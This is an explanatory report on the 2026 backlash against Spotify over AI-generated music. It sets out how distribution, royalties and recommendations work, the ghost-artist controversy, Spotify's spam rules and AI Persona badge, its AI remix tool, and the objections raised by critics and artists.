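# The 2026 backlash against Spotify over AI-generated music

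## What happened in August 2026 and how Spotify works

Spotify is the world's largest music streaming service. Its users pay a monthly subscription or listen to advertisements, and can play almost any commercially released song. Some of the newer songs have no performer. Programs called music generators turn a written description into a finished recording with vocals and instruments, and anyone can release the result. In August 2026 Spotify announced that it would label artist profiles whose identities are AI-generated and stop recommending their music. The company presented this as a step towards openness, but several commentators took it as proof that Spotify had let the problem grow.

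### From the Velvet Sundown to the AI Persona badge

The dispute was about a year old by then. In the summer of 2025, a band called the Velvet Sundown collected millions of streams within weeks and turned out to be an AI project. Carman recalled in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* (2026) that its creators had also circulated AI-generated photographs of the imaginary musicians. In September 2025, Spotify published new rules on cloned voices, spam and disclosure, and said in the same post that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" over the previous twelve months.

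In spring 2026 Spotify added a "Verified by Spotify" badge for artists it had vetted as human. CBS News reported at the time that critics were already attacking the company for letting AI-generated music proliferate. According to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*, outsiders had also started labelling AI music because Spotify did not, and listeners could check whether an artist was real on two independent websites, SoullessMusic and SlopTracker.

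On a visit to Australia in July 2026, Sam Duboff, who heads Spotify's artist marketing and policy, repeated the company's figure of 75 million spam tracks removed. He added that about 100,000 new songs reach the service every day, according to Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks*. The 75 million figure was ten months old, but news sites reported it as new, and some reported it as a count of AI songs. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026), for instance, reported that 75 million AI-generated tracks were removed in 2025 alone. Duboff had added to the confusion by mentioning "AI slop" and "spammy tracks" together, though spam includes much more than AI music.

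On 11 August, Spotify announced the AI Persona badge. From mid-September, the badge would mark the profiles of artists who appear not to be real people, and Spotify would leave their music out of a listener's recommendations unless the listener followed them. The badge is based on the artist's public identity and doesn't indicate how the music was made.

The press reacted quickly. Euronews' *Spotify moves to expose the AI-generated artists flooding its platform* (2026) reported the news alongside a figure from Deezer, a French rival of Spotify, which had counted AI tracks as more than half of its new daily uploads in June. MusicRadar's *Spotify finally get tough on AI slop* said Spotify had at last done "what it should have done years ago". *Spotify to start tagging AI artists on the platform*, from the Irish music site Nialler9, welcomed the loss of recommendations for AI artists but spent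 most of its length on what the badge would miss. Daniel John, a design editor at the website Creative Bloq, had the bluntest headline on 15 August, *Spotify's AI debacle is a mess of its own making*. John wrote that the announcement looked like a "crystal clear admission" that something had gone wrong. Although the headline blames Spotify, the column criticizes media platforms in general for rewarding quantity and novelty, and says they embraced AI and now have to clean up after it.

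By 20 October, Spotify had introduced its AI persona badges and repeated that it had removed 75 million spammy tracks, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Spotify also said that, separately from those deletions, it had taken more than 50 million AI slop and spam tracks out of its recommendations over the past year, according to McNeal (2026) in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*.

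The criticism peaked just as Spotify announced a remedy that went some way towards what critics had been asking for. By announcing a fix, Spotify conceded that there was a problem, and it gave people who had complained in general terms for a year a specific policy to criticize.

The August dispute was mainly about AI-generated songs and the listeners and money they attract. Spotify also carries podcasts and audiobooks, and musicians have other complaints about AI on the platform. According to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, the singer Lorde in July criticised a feature that writes AI summaries of songs and asked that artists be able to opt out.

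### From a text prompt to a listener

Someone with no musical training who wants to release a slow soul ballad can start with a generator such as Suno or Udio. They type a sentence or two describing the song, and the program returns a complete track. Tools of this kind take seconds to do this, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026).

The user cannot send that file directly to Spotify. It has to go through a distributor, a company such as DistroKid, CD Baby or TuneCore that delivers recordings to many streaming services at once and passes the royalties back. Most distributors charge a fee or take a commission, according to Spotify's help page. Artists with a record contract rarely need to arrange this themselves, because their label usually has a distributor already. The person with the soul ballad opens an account with a distributor,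 uploads the audio, and fills in a title and an artist name.

Spotify once tried letting artists upload music without a distributor. *Spotify Is Allowing Indie Artists to Upload Their Music Directly* (Price, 2018) reported the start of a trial for artists who owned their copyrights. Less than a year later, Spotify ended the trial and gave the artists 30 days to find an outside distributor, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Is Shutting Down Direct Distribution*.

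Middlemen such as distributors spare Spotify some practical work. Every recording arrives with metadata (the title, names and credits), and somebody has to correct any errors in it and guard against uploads of music that belongs to someone else. Spotify keeps a list of preferred distributors that meet its standards for both tasks. Apple Music works in much the same way. Apple takes up metadata problems with the distributor, and it works directly only with labels and distributors that have large catalogues and the technical skill to deliver them.

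Another is handling very small sums. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, its guide to which recordings earn money, says distributors take on "significant operational expenses and liabilities" in collecting and paying out royalties. They typically charge $1 to $20 per withdrawal and will not pay out a balance below a minimum, usually $2 to $50. A streaming service that accepted direct uploads would have to handle these payments itself for every hobbyist who uploaded a song.

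This arrangement puts a second company between the uploader and Spotify, and each company can expect the other to do the checking. An AI-generated song can meet both standards on Spotify's help page, good metadata and protection against infringement, because neither requires a human singer.

An uploader can also give the distributor another artist's name, and the recording may then appear on that artist's profile. Spotify acknowledged this problem in September 2025 and said it was working with the leading distributors to test ways to stop such deliveries. It has since introduced Artist Profile Protection, a tool that lets artists approve releases before they appear under their name. As of October 2026, not every artist had it, but McNeal reports that Spotify planned to extend it to all artists by the end of the year.

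If nothing goes wrong, the ballad gets its own artist profile, a page with a name, a picture, a list of releases and perhaps a short biography. Anyone can now play the ballad, but it almost certainly has no listeners yet. People can find it by searching or by following a link from social media, but only if they have some reason to look. An unknown act depends heavily on recommendations, the music that Spotify chooses for a listener.

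Spotify makes two kinds of playlists. Its staff compile editorial playlists, usually around a mood or genre, and a place on a popular one can put a song in front of a large audience overnight. Software compiles algorithmic playlists. The best known is Discover Weekly, a personal playlist of unfamiliar songs that changes every week. The software chooses songs by predicting what a listener will like from what that listener and others with similar habits have played, so a song can appear there without anyone at Spotify having heard it.

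Users and outside companies also make playlists. According to Michigan Public, The Velvet Sundown's songs appeared both in people's Discover Weekly and in third-party playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. The August policy covers editorial and algorithmic recommendations, but it does not clearly cover third-party playlists. Spotify evidently expects AI Personas to keep appearing in some playlists, since it said the badge would show beside individual songs "across playlists".

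### How a stream earns money

A play counts for payment once it has lasted 30 seconds, according to MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*. An artist earns nothing if a listener skips after 20 seconds, and earns no more from a full play of a seven-minute song than from 31 seconds of it. This makes very short tracks appealing to some uploaders.

Spotify sets aside roughly two-thirds of what it earns from music as a royalty pool, with a separate pool for each of its 180 or so markets. Each month it divides the pool among recordings by their share of the streams, so it does not pay a fixed price per stream. In Spotify's own example, a track with 1 percent of all streams receives 1 percent of the money. Spotify pays the label or distributor, which takes its cut and passes on the rest. Songwriters' royalties follow different rules.

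Since April 2024 a recording has had to qualify before it gets any share. It currently needs at least 1,000 streams worldwide in the previous 12 months, from a minimum number of different listeners. Spotify keeps that minimum secret so that nobody can game it with a handful of accounts. TuneCore describes the same rule to its customers.

Spotify counts a song's streams over the past twelve months, and reaching 1,000 doesn't earn royalties for earlier months. Suppose the soul ballad gets 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second, passing 1,000 during the second month. If enough different people were listening, it earns royalties on all 500 streams from the second month, but never on the first 750. If the twelve-month count later drops below 1,000, payments stop, and they resume if it recovers.

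The threshold can leave people who upload in bulk with no income. An uploader whose 1,000 tracks get 900 streams each earns nothing from those 900,000 streams, whereas nine tracks sharing the same total could all qualify. Spotify cites this as a benefit of the rule because it further deters schemes that earn a little from each of hundreds or thousands of recordings. Spotify has also tightened the terms for rain sounds, static and similar recordings. These earn nothing if they run under two minutes and 80 percent less than other recordings if they run longer, according to Soundrop's *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*, a distributor's guide for its customers.

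None of these conditions depends on how a recording was made. Spotify stated in 2025 that it treats all music equally "regardless of the tools used to make it", and an AI-generated track that clears the threshold is paid from the same pool as one recorded by musicians. The AI Persona badge does not change this. That was the main reservation in What Hi-Fi?'s *Spotify is finally doing something to combat AI music*, published the day after the announcement.

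### Kinds of AI music and kinds of abuse

People in this dispute use "AI slop" to mean several different things, and a rule that addresses one may not affect another. "Slop" is also a judgement of quality, and there is no agreed test for it.

In a fully AI-generated track, all the vocals and instruments come from a generator. The usual example on Spotify is Sienna Rose, a singer who does not exist. Ten albums appeared under that name between September and December 2025, and three of the songs reached Spotify's Viral 50, according to MusicRadar. An AI-assisted track is recorded by people who use AI for part of the work, such as a backing vocal or some of the lyrics. MusicRadar describes Boy George's recent tracks this way. Spotify doesn't object to AI-assisted music. But Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, bans anything "wholly or in substantial part" AI-generated, and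 it removed Boy George's tracks in the week before Spotify's announcement.

Three large industry bodies, the IFPI, the RIAA and the Recording Academy, introduced voluntary labels in 2026 that separate AI-generated from AI-assisted recordings. Particular songs can be hard to classify. The Californian rapper Fenix Flexin released the hit "Rubberz" in June 2026 and denied for two months that there was AI on it. Then a co-founder of Treblo, a music generator, said that someone had made the song with Treblo. Flexin answered that he had "never said I didn't use AI" but that AI had nothing to do with the recording process. Whether "Rubberz" counts as generated or assisted depends on whose account one accepts. Nialler9 points out that Spotify's new badge would not apply to it either way, because Fenix Flexin is a real person.

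Complete Music Update's *Spotify to start labelling “AI personas”* (2026) described an AI persona as an artist who doesn't really exist but has a profile full of AI-generated music. The music usually is AI-generated, but Spotify's definition doesn't require it. Someone could write and record every note of an album and still get the badge by releasing it under an invented face. Plenty of early coverage missed this distinction, including John's column, which describes Spotify as relegating "AI generated music" to its own corner.

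Spam is music uploaded to exploit the service. Spotify's list of tactics includes mass uploads, duplicates, titles written to catch searches, and artificially short tracks. AI makes all of these cheaper, but none of them requires it. Gioia, in *Spotify Gives 49 Different Names to the Same Song*, describes a piece of music that sat on the service under 49 titles, and duplication of that kind needs nothing more than a copy of the file. (Who was responsible in that case is a separate matter. Gioia's suspicions fell on the platform more than on any outside uploader.)

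Impersonation means releasing music under a real artist's name, or in an imitation of their voice, without permission. After the Australian band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard took its music off Spotify, someone uploaded a batch of tracks there as "King Lizard Wizard". In another case, described by 404 Media, a scammer published AI-generated songs under a dead musician's name. The offence in these cases is the false name, and Spotify's rule on misdirected releases covers music that is "AI-generated or otherwise".

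Streaming fraud relies on fake listening. Someone has a distributor deliver several hundred recordings, then runs bots or pays for accounts to play each one past the 30-second mark, and collects a share of the royalty pool. The recordings could be by anyone, but AI generators are useful to the fraudster because the scheme needs many recordings and it doesn't matter what they sound like.

Ghost artists also get mixed up with these categories, although the musicians behind them are human. They are made-up names attached to commissioned background music. The journalist Liz Pelly has documented how Spotify fills playlists with such music, licensed at a lower royalty rate, and one composer, Johan Röhr, has released work under more than 650 pseudonyms, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). The practice doesn't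 necessarily involve AI, but it helps explain why many musicians feared, once AI-generated artists arrived, that Spotify would go on to fill its playlists with generated music of its own.

One release can fall into several of these categories. A bulk upload of generated tracks under a dead singer's name, played by bots, is fully AI-generated, spam, impersonation and fraud. On the public evidence, Sienna Rose's albums fall only into the fully AI-generated category, with a persona attached. People disagree most about cases like this one.

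Critics say Spotify caused the problem through its own choices. Spotify replies that it should target deception and spam, not AI itself. A third group wants much stricter rules, up to a ban, and a fourth thinks the restrictions already go too far. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much AI music there is and how much of it people hear, whether Spotify's decisions helped spread it, who loses money, whether anyone can reliably detect AI music, and what listeners want.

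## The critics' case that Spotify made the problem

Critics who hold Spotify responsible for the spread of AI-generated music often combine several accusations. They say the service rewards quantity, was slow to label AI music, profits when music is cheap, and now sells AI features of its own. Dates and product announcements can show what Spotify did about labels and AI features, but its motives are harder to establish. Evidence that it wanted cheap music would have to come from contracts, royalty records or internal messages. Someone could accept that Spotify was slow to label AI music but doubt that it delayed to save money.

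### Rewarding quantity

In a column headlined "a mess of its own making", John argues that streaming and AI both promise infinite content, so combining them is "a recipe for infinite slop". John writes that listeners never asked for synthetic artists and musicians didn't ask to disappear beneath them. John criticizes media platforms in general, mentioning that YouTube and LinkedIn have also had to act against AI content lately.

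Spotify indirectly rewards quantity, even though it pays for streams and not for uploads. A band that spends six months on an album has one chance to find an audience. Someone with an AI music generator could release 300 songs in the same time, lose almost nothing on the 295 that nobody plays, and collect a normal share of the royalty pool on the other five. The 1,000-stream threshold removes the income from songs that fall short of it, but it doesn't raise the cost of producing them.

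The way people listen also helps. Document Journal (2023) pointed out that people who don't pay for each piece of music are more inclined to let a ready-made playlist run in the background. Someone half listening to study music has little reason to look up the performer. John's example is the lo-fi beats people play while they work, which could be by any musician or none.

None of this is unique to Spotify, though. Deezer tags AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and they still account for much of what people upload there. Spotify is the largest service and so presumably the most attractive target, but to blame Spotify in particular, a critic would have to show that its rules led to uploads that would not otherwise have existed. One test would be to compare uploads before and after the threshold took effect in April 2024. John's column doesn't attempt this, and it works better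 as an explanation of why streaming in general attracts cheap music.

### Slow to label

Critics also accuse Spotify of failing to label AI-generated music. In August 2025, YouTube, Meta and TikTok were already taking steps to label AI-generated content and Spotify was not, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). Deezer had started tagging AI songs that June, after its researchers spent two and a half years on a detector. A Spotify spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that labels were coming, and said the company "doesn't police the tools artists use in their creative process". The Velvet Sundown's profile was still up, and the band broke no rule because it wasn't pretending to be an existing artist. Listeners who came across its songs in Discover Weekly got no warning.

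Spotify announced its disclosure rules the next month. It later added optional AI credits, which let artists say how they used AI on a recording. The AI Persona badge was due about fifteen months after Deezer's first tags, and it doesn't label the music itself.

The delay caused some embarrassment at GQ, which had to add a note to an article about a musician called Slime Dot, conceding that Slime Dot was an AI avatar. GQ maintained in the note that the talent behind the music "remains undeniable". 404 Media argues that a label on Spotify would have prevented the confusion, and that users and critics had been begging for one since Suno and Udio made it easy to mass-produce AI music.

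The dates support the critics here, but it is less clear how much blame Spotify deserves as a result. Deezer acknowledged that its tool recognised songs from only some generators and that people could get around it, so an early label on Spotify would have missed some AI music. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the duty to disclose should ideally fall on whoever uploads a song, much as food manufacturers, not grocers, are responsible for food labels. But he thought technology companies had little incentive to enforce disclosure, because more content brings in more advertising money. That reasoning fits social networks better than Spotify, because many Spotify users pay a flat monthly fee however many songs are available.

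Critics would need evidence that Spotify had a workable detector earlier and chose not to use it to show that it delayed on purpose. The public record shows only that Spotify was late and that it cited a principle as its reason for not labelling.

Liz Pelly, the journalist who has written most about Spotify's playlists, told NPR that listeners should be able to see when a track is fully AI-generated and when Spotify is recommending a track because a deal lets it pay a lower royalty rate. Many critics' suspicions about AI begin with such deals.

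### Ghost artists and the price of music

In *“Mood Machine” probes the mysteries of the Spotify playlist*, an extract from her book, Pelly (2025) traces the story to a 2016 report by the trade publication Music Business Worldwide. The publication alleged that Spotify was getting ready-made instrumentals directly from production companies to suit moods and genres such as "chill", jazz and peaceful piano. Producers made the tracks in bulk and released them under names they used only once. Spotify allegedly licensed them at a lower royalty rate than usual and promoted them on its own relaxation playlists, some of which had millions of followers.

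Spotify's internal name for the programme was Perfect Fit Content, or PFC. Pelly described it in Harper's Magazine at the end of 2024. It reached the company's playlist editors in 2017, according to Exclaim!'s *Spotify is filling playlists with ghost artists*. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024) says Pelly reported that the cheaper tracks helped Spotify's profit margins.

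Suppose, for illustration, that the streams on a piano playlist would normally earn rights holders $100,000. If a fifth of those streams go to tracks licensed at half the usual rate, Spotify pays $90,000 instead and, according to the critics, keeps the difference. The real discount may be larger or smaller. Spotify told NPR only that "the terms of each agreement vary".

The best evidence about the musicians came from the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter in 2022. Its reporters matched streaming data with documents from STIM, the Swedish copyright organisation, and found that 20 songwriters were behind more than 500 artist names. One of the names was Ekfat, whose Spotify biography described a classically trained Icelandic beatmaker who had released music only on limited-edition cassettes. Linus Larsson, the paper's technology editor, told Pelly that Ekfat was three Swedish men writing in various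 combinations. One Ekfat track had passed four million streams by the time Pelly wrote her book.

Most of Ekfat's tracks came out through Firefly Entertainment, a Swedish company whose revenue grew tenfold in a few years. Its founder was a close friend of Nick Holmstén, later Spotify's global head of music, and Pelly found that the two had once played in the same power-pop band. The friendship doesn't prove favouritism, but Larsson said it was no coincidence that Firefly had so many places on popular playlists, and former Spotify employees described the company to Pelly as a "PFC provider".

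The extreme case is Johan Röhr, a composer with more than 650 pseudonyms. Stereogum reports that his music appears regularly on Spotify's official playlists. The musician Damon Krukowski, a persistent critic of Spotify, adds that companies connected to Spotify own some of this background music, including Röhr's catalogue. If he is right, Spotify's interest might go beyond a discount, since some of the royalties would go to businesses close to it. How far beyond depends on the connection, which could be anything from part-ownership to an old friendship.

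Spotify has never accepted the term "fake artists". In response to the 2016 report, it said it had found a need for content and looked for suppliers to meet it. In 2025 it told NPR that listeners want background music for certain occasions, that rights holders license this music like any other, and that artists may use whatever names they like. It also said that such music was "a very small portion of the music available on our platform". That describes the music's share of the catalogue, but a few thousand tracks among more than 100 million can still collect a great many streams if they are in the right playlists. Spotify did not deny in the statement that it paid less for these tracks.

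Ghost artists gave people reason to expect AI next. They had already shown that background music could do well without a known performer, a concert or a fan, and a generator can produce the same sort of music without a composer to pay. In April 2023, Document Journal took Spotify's fake artists as a sign that AI tools might flood the service with music optimised for its algorithms. Pelly told NPR that AI-generated music was a slippery slope for technology companies looking to increase streams and cut costs. Krukowski's point was about who owns the background music, and Stereogum linked it to musicians' fear of generated music from Spotify itself.

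By 2025 the two kinds of music were already hard to tell apart. The data company Chartmetric examined a playlist called Peaceful Retreat and could trace only five of the 100 artists directly to people who took credit for their tracks. Chartmetric's *Ghost Artists and the Rise of Perfect Fit Content on Streaming* concluded that such artist names cover a mixture that includes AI-generated projects.

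The critics' argument has a gap, because Spotify pays for outsiders' AI-generated tracks on the same terms as any others and so saves nothing by recommending one over a song by a human band. AI music would save Spotify money, which is the motive critics describe, only if Spotify made it, owned it or licensed it at a discount. Pelly predicted this from Spotify's past behavior, and she didn't tell NPR that it was already happening. Evidence for it would have to be similar to the evidence for PFC: accounts from former employees, or payment records that connect generated tracks to a lower rate.

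Daniel Ek, then Spotify's chief executive, said that AI should help human creators, not replace them. The August 2026 policy is more concrete because it keeps AI Personas out of the editorial playlists where ghost artists did so well. Stereogum thought it would "theoretically" prevent what musicians feared. That caution is sensible because Spotify said it would look for profiles that seem to present photorealistic AI-generated identities, so a piano act with an invented name and a landscape photograph might not count.

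### The AI products Spotify sells

Spotify acknowledges that it is building generative AI products. In October 2025, just over two weeks after publishing its rules on spam and cloned voices, it announced that it would develop "artist-first" AI music products with Sony, Universal and Warner, the three major record companies. Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the distributor Believe also joined. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to develop ‘artist-first’ AI music products*, Spotify promised to reach agreements before launching anything, to let artists and rights holders decide whether to take part, to pay and credit them, and not to replace human artistry. Complete Music Update's *Spotify promises “artist-first AI music products”* (2025) rightly called the partnership "somewhat vague", since Spotify hadn't yet said what the products would be.

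The main one turned out to be a remix tool, which Spotify and Universal announced on 21 May 2026. Premium subscribers will be able to pay extra to have AI rework a song, for example by turning a folk song into a dance track or making it sound like a different artist's cover. The Financial Times reported in October that Spotify was considering charging $4 to $5 a month and hoped to launch the tool in early 2027, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

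A song can be remixed only if the label or publisher licenses its catalogue and the artist then opts in. Merlin, Kobalt and Believe followed Universal in signing licences between August and October, while Sony and Warner were still negotiating at the end of October. Persuading artists has been harder. One person told the Financial Times that current stars were more reluctant than some veteran acts. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, said in October that she would never use AI in her music, though she was talking about her own recordings, not Spotify's tool.

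In November, Spotify's finance chief, Christian Luiga, told investors that the company believed the product was ready but still needed artists to agree to it. Luiga said that launching with too few artists would make no sense, according to Schwarzkopp (2026) in *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*. The opt-in is therefore holding back a product that Spotify considers finished.

The remix tool goes further than Spotify's earlier generative features, such as Personal Podcasts, which let users generate short pieces of audio for themselves. Tubefilter's *Spotify is cracking down on AI slop* (2026) noted in August that Spotify had not yet given users a way to generate anything for the public. The remix tool will do that, and Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* reports that every Spotify user will be able to play the results.

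### Policing one distortion and selling another

Musicians and fans objected as soon as Spotify announced the tool. The most developed argument came in July from Rich Kołodziej, a writer for the music-industry site Hypebot. In *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, Kołodziej (2026) agrees with Spotify about streaming fraud, in which fake listeners make a song look popular and take money from artists who earned their plays. But Spotify is now inviting its users to produce synthetic versions of existing songs in bulk. Kołodziej writes that the listeners will be real this time, but the music will be artificial and derivative, and will probably favour older songs that were already successful. Kołodziej had expected artificial competition to come from fake artists slipping onto the service from outside, but writes that with the remix tool "the platform itself wants to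 build it."

Kołodziej says AI may help someone without money for a studio turn an idea into a song, but objects to using a finished song as raw material. In Kołodziej's view, a song is the result of many decisions, including what to reject, and a cover such as Johnny Cash's version of "Hurt" is worth hearing because another person had a reason to decide differently. People who enjoy remixes for their own sake may not be persuaded, but the argument about market distortion doesn't depend on this view.

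Spotify answers critics of the tool by saying that everyone involved has agreed to it. Alex Norström, one of its two chief executives, described the tool as "grounded in consent, credit, and compensation". He also said he wanted Spotify to be "the one that's legal" (Ross, 2026, *Spotify faces backlash over launch of paid Premium AI remix tool*). Charlie Hellman, its global head of music, told investors that unlicensed covers and remixes were already multiplying and that their value could bypass the people who made the originals, according to WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*. Spotify made these statements in May, before Kołodziej's article appeared, but they answer part of it. Fraudsters take money from artists without asking, whereas remixes made with the tool will pay the original artists, who must first opt in.

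Artists who refuse to allow remixes could still lose income. Luiga said that Spotify would pay for remix streams from the pool, as it does for other songs. Gustav Söderström, the other chief executive, told investors in September that when a fan remixes your song it "increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". That leaves a smaller share for other artists, including those who refused to take part. The new subscription fee could make up for this if enough of it reaches rights holders in general. Luiga said only that Spotify wanted to charge for the feature while preserving margins for itself and its partners.

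Söderström also presented the tool as a source of income for artists from the 1980s and 1990s, who until now could only hope that another musician would cover their songs. Kołodziej predicted that much the same artists would benefit, but considered this a distortion.

Creative Bloq's *The Spotify AI remixing controversy is about more than just music*, published in November, raises a related worry that if songs fans can remix attract more activity and appear in more playlists, other songs could become harder to find, and artists might have to opt in to keep up. This is a forecast about a product that hasn't launched. Checking it would require data on how many streams remixes attract, whose songs they displace, and whether Spotify's software favours remixable songs.

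### What SZA and Lorde objected to

Reports on the August announcement cited the singers SZA and Lorde as prominent critics of AI, but only Lorde's complaint was about Spotify. SZA told the magazine i-D in March that she felt "at war because of AI" and that it was affecting Black music disproportionately. She asked why she was already hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean, a singer who had only just broken through and "can't even collect the streams", according to Skiddle's *SZA criticises AI for “disproportionately” affecting Black music* (2026). *SZA Slams Musicians Using AI* (Lochrie, 2026) reports that in June she attacked musicians who use generators such as Suno.

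A licensed remix tool would meet one of SZA's objections, since an artist in Dean's position could opt out or collect the royalties. It wouldn't address another of her objections, that the Black music coming out of AI was stereotypical "struggle music", because a licence doesn't change what a generator produces.

Lorde objected to Spotify's AI-generated song summaries. Spotify had been testing the feature, which is called "About the Song" and draws on third-party sources, since February 2026. The summary of "Current Affairs", from Lorde's album *Virgin*, described her performing it on tour in her underwear while a dancer poured water over her. She had performed "GRWM" during that scene. On 16 July she posted the summary on Instagram and pointed out the mistake, according to Far Out's *Lorde slams new AI-generated Spotify feature*. She added that attaching an AI-generated meaning to a song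 "right at the source" seemed to limit free interpretation.

Spotify took the text down within a day but didn't offer the opt-out Lorde had asked for, according to The Independent Music Brief's *Spotify's AI Song Descriptions* (2026). The newsletter argues that lesser-known musicians are more exposed than Lorde, because summaries have less online material about them to draw on and they have no large following to help force a correction. In October 2025, Spotify promised that artists could choose whether to take part in the AI music products it was developing with the labels. It asks artists first for the remix tool, which requires licences, but it launched the summaries without giving them a choice.

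## Spotify's case for acting against deception and spam, not against AI

Spotify blames people who use AI to deceive listeners or flood the service, rather than AI-generated music itself. Most of the rules it has introduced since September 2025 depend on what an uploader does or who an artist claims to be. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, calls the approach "anti-fraud rather than anti-AI".

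### Why Spotify won't draw the line at AI

When Spotify explained its position in September 2025, it presented AI as the next in a line of technologies that had changed how people made records, after multitrack tape, synthesizers and Auto-Tune. It described the use of AI as "a spectrum, not a binary". One songwriter might ask a chatbot for a rhyme, another might generate a string part because an orchestra costs too much, and someone else might have Suno produce the whole song. Spotify said the industry shouldn't have to sort every song into "is AI" or "not AI". Duboff also warned reporters against a "false binary", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. In July 2026 he was still saying that it was hard to tell what counts as AI music, TechCentral.ie reported.

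Spotify thinks an artist's identity is easier to establish than their use of AI. In its August 2026 announcement, the company contrasted the many ways of using AI with the question of whether a profile represents an actual human, on which it said it could "help make a clear determination". The company has a point about the evidence. A working musician usually leaves traces outside the recording, such as concert dates, old photographs and people who have met them, but often only the person who made a track knows whether the drums came from a generator.

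The argument that AI use falls on a spectrum is weaker. A ban on every use of AI would affect many ordinary musicians, but a song made entirely from a text prompt isn't a borderline case, and a service can write a rule for such songs without settling the harder cases. Tidal, a smaller rival, will start rejecting fully AI-generated music on 9 December 2026, according to iMusician. Spotify would do better to argue that such a rule works only as well as detectors can identify fully generated songs.

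Identity has borderline cases too. A songwriter who hates being photographed might use an AI-generated portrait of someone who doesn't exist. Spotify then has to decide whether the profile represents the real songwriter or the invented person.

### The September 2025 rules

Spotify allows a recording to impersonate a singer's voice only if that singer has authorised it. The rule applies whether or not the impersonation was made with AI. Artists can therefore license their voices to AI projects, and people can use those voices under the licence.

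Spotify already had a procedure, which it calls "content mismatch", for music delivered to the wrong artist's profile. It promised to put more people and money into the procedure, shorten the wait for a review, and let artists report a mismatch before the music is released.

The spam filter looks for uploaders and tracks that use known spam tactics, so someone who uploads 500 loops of 31 seconds each is an obvious target. The filter tags these uploaders and tracks, and Spotify stops recommending the music. Spotify justified the filter by pointing to the money at stake, since its total music payouts had grown from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024. Unchecked spam takes a share of the royalty pool from musicians who follow the rules.

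The spam filter best fits Spotify's argument because it can catch much of the spam without anyone knowing whether a track is AI-generated. Five hundred copies of a human-made rain recording are as much a problem as 500 generated ones. But the filter could mistake honest people who release a lot of music, such as a prolific composer of background pieces, for content farms. Spotify said it would introduce the filter "conservatively" to avoid penalising the wrong uploaders.

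The third measure let artists disclose their use of AI. Spotify backed a standard for AI credits developed through DDEX, an industry body that sets common formats for the data that labels and distributors send to streaming services. Artists tell their distributor where they used AI, such as in the vocals, instruments or post-production. The distributor sends this information to Spotify with the title and other credits, and Spotify displays it. Other services can show the same information because the format is an industry standard.

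Spotify named 19 partners for the scheme, including DistroKid and CD Baby. None of the three major labels was on the list, though Music Business Worldwide understood that they were in talks with Spotify and broadly supported the policies. Spotify also promised not to rank a track lower because the artist had disclosed AI use. Without that promise, artists would have had a good reason not to disclose it.

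### Checking names and people in 2026

Spotify's additions in 2026 were mostly about identity. In March it began testing Artist Profile Protection, which lets artists approve releases under their name. Gülen (2026) reports in *Spotify tests artist release approval tool to fight misattribution* that only approved tracks count towards the artist's statistics and feed into recommendations. Bushey (2026) noted the following month in *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music* that Apple Music and YouTube Music have similar tools.

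The tool helps stop uploaders from using an artist's exact name to get onto that artist's profile. It would do less about "King Lizard Wizard", because an imitator with a slightly different name can have its own profile. For dead musicians, whoever manages their catalogue would have to give approval on their behalf.

To get the Verified by Spotify badge, a light green tick, an artist needs steady listener activity, a record of following Spotify's policies, and signs of a real presence on and off the service, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts. According to That Eric Alper's *Spotify Launches Verified by Spotify Badge to Help Listeners Identify Real Artists*, people at Spotify review the evidence, and profiles that seem mainly to represent AI-generated artists were not eligible at launch.

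These criteria favour musicians who already have a career. A teenager who has just recorded a first song at home has no concerts, no merchandise and few listeners, so the lack of a tick is weak evidence that an artist isn't human.

In August, Spotify said it had verified more than 99 percent of the artists listeners actively search for. That figure doesn't account for music people hear through recommendations or background playlists without searching for it, which is how the Velvet Sundown reached many of its listeners.

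Two more features give listeners background information. SongDNA shows who contributed to a track, and Artist Details uses Spotify's own data to list an artist's career milestones, past releases and tours. Neither feature detects AI, but listeners who check them may find it odd if an artist has ten albums, no collaborators and no concerts.

Spotify shows the AI disclosures it promised in 2025 as "AI Credits" in the song details of its mobile app. By August artists were submitting tens of thousands of credits a day. That number can't be compared directly with the roughly 100,000 songs that arrive daily, because one song might carry several credits and some credits may belong to older songs. Still, many musicians seem willing to disclose that they use AI when doing so carries no penalty.

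### How the AI Persona badge works

Spotify's help page defines an AI Persona as an artist whose public identity represents "an AI-generated photorealistic human". The word "photorealistic" excludes cartoon characters like the ones Gorillaz have performed behind since around 2000, which nobody mistakes for people. Spotify is concerned with profiles that could fool someone, and says listeners have told it they dislike finding out that a seemingly human artist is an AI-generated persona.

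A profile can get the badge in two ways. One is for artists to declare themselves AI Personas, which they have been able to do since 11 August by changing a setting in Spotify for Artists, the company's dashboard for musicians. If they change their minds, they have to ask Spotify to remove the badge.

Spotify also looks for undeclared AI personas. Its reviewers examine the identity an artist presents, including the name and images. They use "AI investigative tools" alongside human judgement, according to Music Week's *Spotify to flag AI-generated artists with new 'AI Persona' badge*. Spotify's advice to artists also mentions header images and album artwork, so replacing only the profile picture might not be enough to avoid a badge.

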